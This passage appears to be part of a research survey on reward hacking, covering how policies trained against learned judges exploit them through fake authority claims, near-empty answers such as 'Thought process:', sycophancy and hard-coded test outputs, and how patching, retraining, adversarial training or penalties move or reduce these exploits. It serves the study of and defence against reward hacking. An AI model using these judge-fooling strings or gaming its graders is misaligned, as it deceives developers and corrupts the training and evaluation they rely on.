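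In the other two runs, the rule blocked the family that the policy had originally exploited first. Against Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, the policy moved to the family with the next-highest exposure. Against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a maths model serving as judge, it moved to claims of authority, which ranked third by exposure among the remaining families. Fake system notices ranked first. The judge accepted them on 30 per cent of problems, but it also accepted 26 per cent of the starting policy's answers, so the notices brought almost no advantage. The expected-advantage score explains why the notices did not spread, but it also failed to predict the move to claims of authority, which it ranked second.

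Blocking the original exploit delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Lyu and colleagues checked only every 10 steps, so 10 was the shortest delay they could have recorded. The replacement answers were as wrong as the originals. In both runs, the exploit moved elsewhere after little extra training, though two runs are few.

Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the three runs that exposure predicted correctly, exploitation began at steps 60, 80 and 50, against predictions of 55, 61 and 66. By the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument, a replacement should resemble the blocked exploit, but exposure doesn't depend on resemblance. If the policy often writes "{" and sometimes writes "Thought process:", and the judge accepts both, blocking one can lead the policy to exploit the other even though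 they have little in common.

### Later takeovers

A second exploit can also replace the first without any patch. In two of the runs with only two planted families, the policy first adopted "{", which the judge accepted on 69 per cent of problems. It later switched to "Thought process:", which the judge accepted on 86 per cent. The second exploit began to spread 10 steps after the first in one run and 130 steps after in the other. Before training, the second exploit's exposure had been only 1.46 and 1.24.

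Under the expected-advantage formula, a family of exploits can gain only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. The average acceptance rate is perhaps 20 per cent at the start, but it approaches 69 per cent when "{" fills most of each group. In all six runs where a second family spread, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

The policy must still be producing the second exploit when this happens. In one run, empty claims of proof had a higher false-positive rate than the exploit that spread first, but they had already disappeared from the policy's answers and never took over. A developer who patches a judge partway through training and continues with the same policy should therefore measure the policy's propensity for each exploit again. Blocking the family with the highest false-positive rate may also be more useful than the four masked runs suggest,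 since it could prevent a later takeover even when it doesn't change which exploit spreads first.

### What a patch has to lower

A patch's effect on other exploit families can matter a lot. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step and the developer knows of three exploit families, one of which relies on claims of authority. A narrow patch makes the judge reject all claims of authority and changes nothing else. A broad patch does the same and also halves the judge's false-positive rates on the other two families.

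| Exploit family | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure before | After the narrow patch | After the broad patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of authority | 2% | 0.6 | 3.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty claims of proof | 1% | 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| Lone symbols | 0.3% | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

After the narrow patch, empty claims of proof have the highest exposure. According to the timing formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their main runs, exploitation would begin around step 119 instead of step 89. The delay depends on the gap between the two highest exposures before the patch. If they were equal, the patch would not delay exploitation.

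After the broad patch, every exposure is below 1.92, the lowest at which the main runs showed exploitation. That makes exploitation less likely, but it could still happen. If the timing formula held at these lower exposures, empty claims of proof would start rising sharply around step 243, within a 300-step run. Their expected advantage is also still positive if the judge accepts 20 per cent of ordinary answers.

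The number of errors that a patch removes can be a poor guide to its value. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted certain wrong answers. One wrong answer passed on every problem, while others passed on only one problem each. Two patches removed equal numbers of these errors, but accuracy after training was 98.7 per cent when the patch removed the shared error and 90.9 per cent when it removed the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap averaged 38 points. The verifier's scores stayed above 97 per cent throughout, so a developer could not have used them to identify the better patch.

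The gap arises largely because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem can make it more likely on others, and rejecting it can make it less likely on others. The verifier never rejected the shared error. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the 38-point gap shrank to 6. The answers were only two digits long, so a shared error meant the same two digits each time. It is not known whether the effect is as large for broader habits in language models.

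Li and colleagues' result also suggests refining exposure, which multiplies an exploit's average frequency by the judge's average acceptance rate. Suppose an exploit makes up 4 per cent of the policy's answers on half the prompts and never appears on the rest, and the judge always accepts it on the first half and never on the rest. The averages are 2 per cent and 0.5, which give an exposure of 2.56. But the policy collects 5.12 rewards per step, because it produces the exploit only where the judge accepts it.

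A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and make the policy less likely to produce the exploit. *Countdown-Code* removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, and cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The share of problems that the model really solved reached about 78 per cent, the highest in any condition. Finding the cheating examples required an exact test of correctness, but only once.

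A masking rule is a limited stand-in for a real patch, since retraining can change a judge's verdicts on every family, for better or worse. Fine-tuning for accuracy seems to have made Huang and colleagues' verifier much more willing to accept "{", although the two versions also used slightly different grading instructions. A broad repair was more successful in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents. An agent in training had learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex strings of code, which led the judge to accept wrong results. The benchmark's developers added a general style check and report that it prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. Verifiers retrained on degenerate answers provide a more direct test of whether training on labels from one family also lowers the judge's false-positive rates on others.

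## How far a judge generalizes from the exploits it is shown

A label on an exploit records that the output is bad but not why. The judge has to infer the reason from the examples, and several reasons may fit them equally well. Suppose a developer labels thousands of answers that falsely state "I have verified this result". The retrained judge may have only memorized those answers. It may have learned to reject false claims of having checked a result, however they are worded, or all unsupported claims of correctness. Or it may have learned to penalize the word "verified".

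| What the judge learned | A labelled exploit | "A second calculation confirms this" (false) | "Experts agree with this answer" (false) | An honest answer that says "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact answers | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Variants of the claim | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The whole family | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| A wrong surface cue | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |

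All four judges would pass a replay of the exploits they were shown, but a fresh attacker would need a different method against each. If the judge memorized the answers, the attacker only has to reword them. If it learned the variants, the attacker has to make a different unsupported claim. If it learned the whole family, the attacker needs an exploit that works for another reason, such as padding. If it learned the wrong cue, the attacker only has to drop one word.

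### Verifiers and near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, retrained a verifier on one kind of empty answer and tested it on others. They had noticed that a judge could accept empty answers when a policy in training collapsed into writing ones such as "Solution", which its judge accepted. Their tests used ten such answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers such as "Thought process:", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

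To make the patch, they had a language model solve 20,000 training problems and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically announced what the problem asked for. They labelled these sentences wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test answers was among them. The control was an existing verifier trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples.

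On a test set of mixed school and university subjects, the control accepted the ten answers only 0.1 per cent of the time on average, so the patch had little to improve. On a harder set of open-ended reasoning questions, the patch cut acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9 to 2.0 per cent, of a colon from 11.0 to 2.9, and of a blank space from 11.5 to 0.1. The patched verifier agreed with human graders and with GPT-4o about as well as the best alternatives did, so it had not simply become stricter. A patched 32-billion-parameter version still accepted a comma 5.1 per cent of the time on the harder set.

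The verifier learned more than exact strings, since training on labelled English sentences also made it accept punctuation less often. But the ten test answers were all of one kind. None contains a solution, so a judge could reject them all by learning that an answer has to contain one. That wouldn't help it against a full page of wrong working that ends by falsely claiming the result was checked. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying cues that appear late in a solution, such as apparent self-verification. Their error rates also cover only fixed answers, and an attacker searching for new ones might find some that the verifier accepts more often.

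Even so, the reduction from 11 to 2 per cent could matter in training. The expected-advantage formula implies that an exploit with an 11 per cent acceptance rate can spread on problems where the policy almost always fails. At 2 per cent, it can spread on few of them.

Retraining a judge on ordinary labelled answers is a much less reliable fix than retraining it on exploits. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier on labelled answers that included no exploits. On answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with it scored only 55.6 on a set of maths benchmarks, compared with 57.3 with the original verifier and 55.0 with rules alone, so the learned verifier lost most of its advantage over rules.

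In Zhao and colleagues' tests, training on ordinary labels had the opposite effect. On the mixed-subject set, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model accepted the ten empty answers 9.0 per cent of the time, while the control, trained only on ordinary labels, accepted them 0.1 per cent of the time. Two differences between the studies might explain this. Huang and colleagues' verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while the control gave its verdict directly, and Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that reasoned first were easier to fool. Their fine-tuned verifier was also given the original question, and Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from a judge's instructions made it much less vulnerable. The rise in exploits that Huang and colleagues saw may therefore have come partly from the instructions rather than the labels.

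### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Researchers studied the same problem in image classifiers several years earlier. An attacker alters a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it, and the developer responds by training the classifier on altered photographs, which is called adversarial training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training on one type of alteration protects against the others.

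The experiments used photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, and 32 attacks of five types at different strengths. Three types limited how much the pixel values could change. L∞ capped the largest single change, L₂ capped the Euclidean length of all the changes, and L₁ capped the sum of their sizes. The JPEG type altered the image's compressed encoding, and the elastic type warped the picture by shifting pixels. The attack program searched for new alterations against each trained classifier.

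Training classifiers on strong elastic attacks generally made them more accurate against those attacks but less accurate against all four other types. Training on L₂ attacks generalized much better. Classifiers trained on L₂ attacks were slightly less accurate against L∞ attacks than classifiers trained on L∞ attacks, but somewhat more accurate against every other type.

A larger study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), measured protection against attacks that the classifier had never seen. Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers and scored them on six attack types: L₁, elastic, JPEG, simulated fog, simulated snow and a textured noise called Gabor. For each type they added up the classifier's accuracy at six attack strengths and compared it with the best accuracy that training on that very attack could achieve:

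$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of this classifier at strength } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy after training on the attack itself}}$$

Averaged over the six attack types, an ordinary classifier scored 14.0 and the best L₂-trained classifier scored 50.7. L₂ training helped against every unseen type except fog, even types that looked nothing like L₂ attacks, but it gave only about half the score that training directly on each type would have given. Adding L∞ attacks to the L₂ training doubled the computation and raised the score only to 50.9.

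Heavier training on one attack could reduce the benefit against others. As Kang and colleagues raised the strength of L∞ training from 4 to 32, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the score against unseen types fell from 42.3 to 31.8. They suggest that the classifier had begun to overfit to L∞ alterations. A developer who tested only the attack used in training would have taken this for progress. Mixing random, non-adversarial alterations into the training images instead raised the unseen score from 13.2 to 23.2.

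*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended classifiers on small images under nine attack types at 20 strengths each. On a similar scale, the best average score was 67.76, but no classifier scored above 3.30 against the attack that hurt it most, and all of them did worse than random guessing against that attack. Attacks that moved pixels around were generally the hardest to defend against, and no classifier scored above 38.48 on the elastic type.

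Dai and colleagues also found that extra training data raised the average result but left the worst case about the same, while longer training raised the average and lowered the worst case. Larger networks tended to do worse than small ones, which they attribute to overfitting the attacks seen in training. The worst case usually matters more for a learned judge, because training a policy against the judge concentrates the policy's answers on whichever exploit family works.

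### Several attacks on judges of text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested transfer between attack types on reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which also covers models that rank search results. They took prompts from a benchmark that supplies one good answer and three bad ones for each, and edited the bad answers until the reward model scored them above the good one. Each search for edits ran for up to 512 steps and tried 256 candidates per step.

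Some edits added, deleted or swapped characters and words at random. Others used the judge's gradients to pick replacement tokens, and the rest used a language model to propose words that fit the context. In a separate test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and checked whether the answer's score went up.

They trained reward models with several methods, most of which penalized the model whenever an altered answer outscored the original. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The three middle columns show the average number of steps the attacker needed, with failed searches counted as 512. The last column shows how often an inserted sentence raised the score.

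| Trained on | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| Small shifts in the words' numerical representations | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23% |
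| All except paraphrases | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Every training method gave some protection against every attack, but usually the most against the kind of attack used in training. Training on inserted sentences made editing attacks slower, but training on edits gave little protection against inserted sentences. Combining the methods gave the best result, or tied for it, on every measure.

None of the methods trained on fluent word swaps, so the results against them show how the judge handled an unseen type of attack. The combined training raised the number of steps this attack needed from 49 to 83, but the attack still succeeded in 97.0 per cent of cases, down from 99.3. Against gradient-guided swaps, which were part of the training, the success rate fell from 95.3 to 64.7 per cent. The unseen type was also fairly similar to gradient-guided swaps, since both replace parts of the text.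 Measured by the number of steps an attack needed, the judge did become less exploitable, but the improvement was much smaller against attacks not used in training.

Training a judge against one exploit can make another easier. For models that reorder search results, training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of such insertions from 21.1 to 0.2 per cent, but it also cut the number of steps that gradient-guided swaps needed from 62 to 52.

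A policy in training is unlikely to write answers full of swapped characters, so Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models in RLHF. They trained 8-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and against reward models with the combined training, then had another language model compare the policies' answers. Policies trained against the combined-training reward models won 46.3 per cent of comparisons and lost 42.6 per cent with the weaker of two KL penalties, and won 46.1 per cent and lost 39.9 per cent with the stronger one. They also stayed closer to their starting point.

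The advantage is small but statistically significant, and it probably doesn't come from better accuracy on ordinary comparisons, because a judge with heavier adversarial training predicted held-out preferences less well than the ordinary judge and still produced better policies. Even the ordinary judge improved the policy overall, so the test didn't reach severe overoptimization. It measured only general quality, so it doesn't show whether the policies found fewer exploits or milder ones.

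### Signs that exploits share a structure

Retraining a judge on some exploits would be more likely to protect it against others if different exploits raised its score through the same internal features. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They assembled 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and an exploit. The exploits followed 13 patterns, including fake authority, missing steps in legal reasoning, deleted caveats, off-topic answers and polished writing that hides errors. In the legal and policy pairs, the two answers were almost equal in length on average, so a judge could not tell them apart by length alone.

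A reward model of this kind turns an answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and computes the score as a weighted sum, *w* · *h*. Write Δ*h* for the exploit's numbers minus the good answer's. The exploit's lead is then *w* · Δ*h*. For each model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four legal and policy patterns that fooled it most and averaged Δ*h* over the training pairs in which the exploit had won. This gave one direction per pattern. They then subtracted from *w* the part that lies along these directions, *Pw*, multiplied by a strength α:

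$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w, \qquad \text{new lead} = w \cdot \Delta h - \alpha\,(Pw) \cdot \Delta h$$

The right-hand equation implies that such a repair can remove an unlabelled exploit's lead only if the exploit's Δ*h* overlaps with the part of *w* that the edit removed. Honest answers with the same overlap also lose points. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edit penalized these features rather than just ignoring them.

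On new examples of the targeted patterns, the edited judges preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often than the originals, which is 13.7 points better than the stronger of two fine-tuning methods. Because these examples were variants of known exploits, the off-topic and polished-writing pairs are a better test, as neither the edit nor the fine-tuning used them. Averaged over the eight models, the share of correct preferences rose by 5.7 points on off-topic answers and fell by 1.1 points on polished writing. Most of the off-topic gain came from three models that had started near or below chance, and the largest model got worse at both.

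The edited judges also improved on a separate benchmark in seven of eight cases, but Liu and colleagues had consulted that benchmark when choosing α. They did not train a policy against any of the edited judges. Their results suggest that examples of the same pattern share structure, with only patchy overlap between families.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between families more directly and trained new policies. They first trained two models against each other. A policy called the Hacker trains for high scores from a frozen reward model, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognize the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also gets more reward when the Auditor misses its exploits, so it keeps changing its methods.

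The developer then freezes the Auditor and trains a new policy on a reduced reward,

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where *A* is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and γ sets how severe the reduction is. At the best settings, good answers kept about 80 per cent of their reward and exploits kept 5 to 7 per cent.

The three exploit families were sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), excessive length, and code gaming, such as hard-coding the outputs that a test expects. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or on length detected the other with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, not far below its performance on the family it was trained on. When an Auditor was trained on code gaming and tested on another family, or the reverse, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62, close to guessing. The table shows what the newly trained policies did.

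| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

Transfer between sycophancy and length worked nearly as well as direct training, and is the clearest case in which learning about one exploit family protected against another during fresh optimization. Transfer to and from code gaming is less convincing. Those numbers also fell, but in Beigi and colleagues' main experiments, a KL penalty with no Auditor reduced sycophancy to 52–58 per cent, length to 254–271 tokens, and code gaming to 42–48 per cent. An Auditor that can barely recognize an exploit may work in much the same way, by lowering rewards in general, which keeps the policy closer to where it started.

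Exploitation also spread from one family to another. The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only on code gaming rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. This is another reason to measure a policy's propensity for each exploit again after patching the judge partway through training.

Beigi and colleagues also tried the usual repair of retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits, then trained a new policy against the retrained reward model. They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model.

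| | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Trained against the original judge | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Trained against the retrained judge | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Trained with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining prevented about three quarters of the rise in sycophancy and a little under half of the rise in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues say a gap remains because the retrained judge is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks continuously. But the Auditor was also frozen while the policy trained, and both systems scored every answer, so this can't be the whole explanation. The remaining code gaming belonged to the same family as the labelled exploits, so retraining more likely left the original weakness partly unfixed than pushed the policy to a new kind of exploit. However, the experiment counted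 only three families of exploit, so retraining would still have appeared to work if the policy had switched to a fourth.

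## Retraining reward models and optimizing against them again

Baldo and colleagues searched for exploits of any kind, whereas Beigi and colleagues limited their search to a few families. They used a language model to read samples of their policy's counselling replies throughout training and describe any bad habits that seemed to earn high scores. They then retrained the judge on these habits, trained a new policy against it and searched again.

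### Retraining on a list of discovered habits

The original judge was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the policy had 35 billion parameters. Every five steps, the language model read 32 recent replies and their scores. Over 200 steps, it described 20 patterns in the replies, such as asking several questions at once, restating the client's words at length, and explaining the science behind a simple exercise.

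Each new training pair contained two replies to the same prompt. The rejected reply showed at least one of the listed habits, while the preferred reply showed none and scored above the 75th percentile on the original judge. These pairs made up a third of the retrained judge's data, yet the quality of the policy trained against that judge rose and then fell as before. Baldo and colleagues present this run as a pair of curves, without figures for the peak or the end, so the two declines are hard to compare exactly.

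The second search found 15 habits. Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from the first 20, but the titles that the language model gave the habits overlap a good deal.

| Found with the original judge | Found with the retrained judge |
|---|---|
| Stacked multi-part questions | Stacked multi-part questions |
| Excessive reflective restatement before question | Excessive restatement before question |
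| Either/or option menu framing | Stacking multiple choice options in questions |
| Over-explaining technique rationale | Over-explaining clinical rationale |
| No counterpart | Excessive brevity as false naturalness |
| No counterpart | Premature follow-up after activity assignment |

Based on the full descriptions, about six of the 15 habits were already on the first list, another four are close to habits on it, and five have no clear counterpart. The overlap isn't conclusive, because the language model's instructions gave length inflation and stacked questions as typical examples, which may have made it more likely to report them.

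When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against the original judge alone, more than 90 per cent of its final replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. They give no such count for the retrained judge. Exploitation continued after the retraining, and knowing how often each habit occurred would help show whether it had moved elsewhere. If the old habits had become rare, the retraining worked on them and the policy moved on to others. If they were still common, the retraining failed to fix even the faults it targeted.

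The clearest sign that the exploits moved is the habit of being too brief. The retrained judge gave high scores to some replies that were little more than "Night." or "Talk soon." Most of the habits on the first list involved padding, so the new pairs may have created this exploit by teaching the judge that shorter replies are better.

The rule for choosing preferred replies could also have passed undiscovered biases to the retrained judge. Suppose the original judge overrates replies that flatter the client, and flattery isn't on the list. It appears in 20 per cent of all replies but in 40 per cent of those that score above the 75th percentile. If the rejected replies contain flattery at the ordinary rate, about 4,800 of the 15,000 new pairs will have a flattering reply on the preferred side only, and about 1,800 will have one on the rejected side only. Retraining on these pairs would teach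 the judge to favour flattery.

Some of the faults are also hard to express as labels on single replies. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is harmful only when most replies do it. A judge that scores one reply at a time can penalize "Okay" everywhere or nowhere, but it can't penalize only its overuse. With the original judge, about half of the fall in the benchmark score came from one of its five criteria, which covers natural language and freedom from repeated phrases. Scoring replies one at a time isn't the whole explanation, because quality still declined in a separate experiment where the judge was given up to four of the policy's replies from the same conversation.

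The retraining experiment covers one task, and other researchers cannot repeat it because the judge and the conversations are private. It shows that a large targeted patch can fail to prevent exploitation. It is weaker evidence that the patch moved the exploits elsewhere, because the patch may not have removed some of the original ones.

### Penalizing habits while the policy trains

Baldo and colleagues' preferred method, Dynalize, leaves the judge alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

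$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

*B*ₜ is the list of penalties active at step *t*, and *h*ⱼ is 1 if the reply shows habit *j* and 0 otherwise. A smaller language model checks every reply against the whole list. Each penalty subtracts λ = 0.5 points. The system can add one penalty every five steps, and it drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The tests used the original counselling judge and a public reward model for short stories. The counselling benchmark is scored from 1 to 6 and the story benchmark from 0 to 100.

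| | Peak | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, judge alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, judge alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller, but did not eliminate it. Baldo and colleagues report that the penalties also helped with the retrained judge. Using penalties did not require retraining a judge or restarting the policy, but a second model had to check every reply.

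A penalty can only target a habit that has already appeared. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent without penalties, and it rose in the same way with penalties until one explicitly covered the habit. In the story task, nearly every story by the unpenalized policy eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The list of penalties is also rare evidence of what happens after each exploit is blocked. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, describe slightly different ways of lecturing the client about why something works. A separate check was supposed to reject duplicates, so either it missed these or the policy kept finding forms of lecturing that the existing penalties didn't cover. The second explanation would be close to what the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument predicts.

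New habits also kept appearing. The system added six penalties in the first 50 steps and six in the last 50. But most of the later habits were less common and disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, while some of the early ones persisted at low rates until the end. The number of discoveries therefore overstates how exploitative the policy's replies were. Measured by quality, the penalties came close to shrinking the exploitation, at least for 200 steps.

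### Relabelling whatever the policy writes

A developer can train the judge on fresh comparisons of the latest policy's answers, so that it learns their faults from the data and the developer doesn't have to list them. Wolf and colleagues tested this method over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their judges had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers.

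In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The gold model chose the better answer in every pair, and a new judge learned from these choices. A policy then trained against the new judge for 6,000 steps. In the most successful version, this training restarted each round from the original policy, before any reinforcement learning, so the attack on each judge had the same starting point and number of steps.

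The gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large divergences. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues compared training the judge on labels from the latest round alone, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on all the labels collected so far. Using all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round this judge had four times as many comparisons as the first one, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization. But the judge trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first judge,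 which had the same number. New labels on the optimized policy's answers were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on ordinary answers.

Average scores showed only part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the judge's scores and the gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the mismatch grew again when the policy moved far enough from its starting point, though it grew fastest in the first round. The later judges were reliable over a wider range of outputs, but none was reliable on all outputs.

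Repairing the judge did not reliably fix a policy that had already exploited it. When each policy continued from the previous one, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had made the policy's answers less varied. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's starting point worked better, but still did not rescue the worst runs. A developer who patches a judge partway through training may therefore underestimate how much the patch improved the judge, because the policy can keep behaving in ways that the new judge correctly rejects.

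Repeated relabelling would have nothing left to correct if it reached a performatively stable judge, which stays the same when retrained on the outputs of a policy optimized against it. Wolf and colleagues explain that a known theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a judge only if small changes in the judge lead to small changes in the policy's outputs. Policy optimization generally violates this condition, because a small change in two scores can give a different answer the highest score, and the policy will switch to that answer.

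Wolf and colleagues' results are the best evidence that retraining can reduce what a fresh policy gains from a judge's mistakes. However, they come from very small models and a simulated labeller whose judgments stay consistent however many it makes. Wolf and colleagues also measured scores rather than exploit families, so the policies may have found new exploits in each round that did less damage than the old ones.

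### Training an adversary to find exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for exploits before an ordinary policy could find them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary to write answers that one judge scores highly and another scores very poorly. With *R*₁ for the judge under attack and *R*₂ for the other, the adversary's reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

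The threshold *T*(*x*) is the average score that *R*₁ gives to the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The constant *C* ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it, so the adversary has to reach the threshold first. After that, it gains most by lowering the other judge's score, because λ is between 8 and 12. When the two judges were weighted equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93 to 16 per cent.

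Bukharin and colleagues kept only answers that scored above the threshold and on which the two judges' disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's answers. Disagreement is a poor guide to quality in ordinary cases. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on the starting policy's answers and −0.70 on the adversary's, so the method depends on pushing the disagreement to extremes.

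Each of the adversary's answers becomes the rejected half of a pair, without human labeling. The preferred half is an answer from the starting policy that *R*₁ scored above average. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new judge from scratch. They then trained the adversary against the new judge and repeated the process, stopping after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded.

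In a simulated setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, the adversary's first attacks fooled an 8-billion-parameter judge on all 128 test prompts. An attack succeeded if its answer scored above average with the judge and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold model. An ordinary policy trained for three times too long met these criteria on only 1.3 per cent of prompts. It mostly wrote decent answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

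The adversary also fooled three leading public reward models, and human reviewers confirmed between 79 and 100 per cent of its successes. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The attacks hardly transferred from one model to another. Bukharin and colleagues did not retrain these public models, so their evidence about retraining comes from the 8-billion-parameter judges.

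Ordinary policies trained against the repaired judges did better too. In the simulated setting, they reached only a slightly higher peak but lost much less quality afterwards. With real preference data, they kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary judge. These results are more informative than the failure of the adversary's last attack, because an ordinary policy searches differently and doesn't need two judges to disagree.

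It is unclear why training on gibberish and missing punctuation would protect against the milder exploits that ordinary policies find, but the judges may have learned to give low scores to anything unfamiliar. A judge could get the new pairs right this way, because the preferred answer always came from the starting policy and the rejected answer was very unlike it. This would discourage many kinds of exploits, but also good answers that are unusual. The small gain in peak quality fits this explanation, as does the tendency of policies trained against Tamber and colleagues' hardened judges to stay closer to their starting point. However, the repaired judge did slightly better on a standard test of reward models, with 84.0 per cent correct compared with 83.3, so it had not become worse at telling ordinary answers apart.

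The method systematically misses exploits that fool both judges, because the adversary needs their scores to diverge. In the simulated setting, the judges had learned from the same data and differed only in the random order of training. If long answers were overrated in that data, both judges would probably overrate them. The attack's failure after two rounds therefore means that it could no longer find answers on which the judges disagreed in the way it needed, and errors they shared may have remained.

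Performance peaked at around 1,000 added adversarial examples and then declined, probably because the adversary's answers were too similar to one another. Two rounds of repair tripled the total processor time, from 224 to 672 hours on the same type of chip.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a related repair to safety training. One model writes harmful requests, with a harmful and a safe response to each. The method sorts the failures by whether the judge, the policy or both went wrong. It retrains the judge on the responses that fooled it, mixed with ordinary helpful answers and examples that discourage needless refusals, then trains the policy against the retrained judge. The paper reports safer behaviour on several benchmarks after one cycle. These results measure the repaired policy, so they don't show how hard it would be for a new attacker to fool the repaired judge.

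### Updating the judge continuously

If a judge becomes unreliable as the policy changes, a developer can update it during training instead of waiting for the policy to go wrong. *Cooper* (2025) compared a fixed judge with one updated alongside the policy, using maths problems. With the fixed judge, the policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120, from 58 per cent to below 52, while the judge's scores jumped to nearly 1.0. With the updated judge, the scores stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05 per cent. As in Bukharin and colleagues' simulated setting, updating the judge mainly prevented a collapse rather than producing a much higher peak.

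*CoRe* (2026) describes the same problem in video generation, where a fixed judge's scores rose as image quality fell. It attributes this to a lack of labels for the new kinds of output that optimization creates, and its remedy is to keep refitting the judge to the generator's current samples.

Updating the judge frequently doesn't guarantee stability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the judge and the policy, and reports that earlier methods of this kind collapsed after some number of batches. Its own method needed an extra adjustment to avoid this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may also settle on a new form of exploitation that is harder to see.

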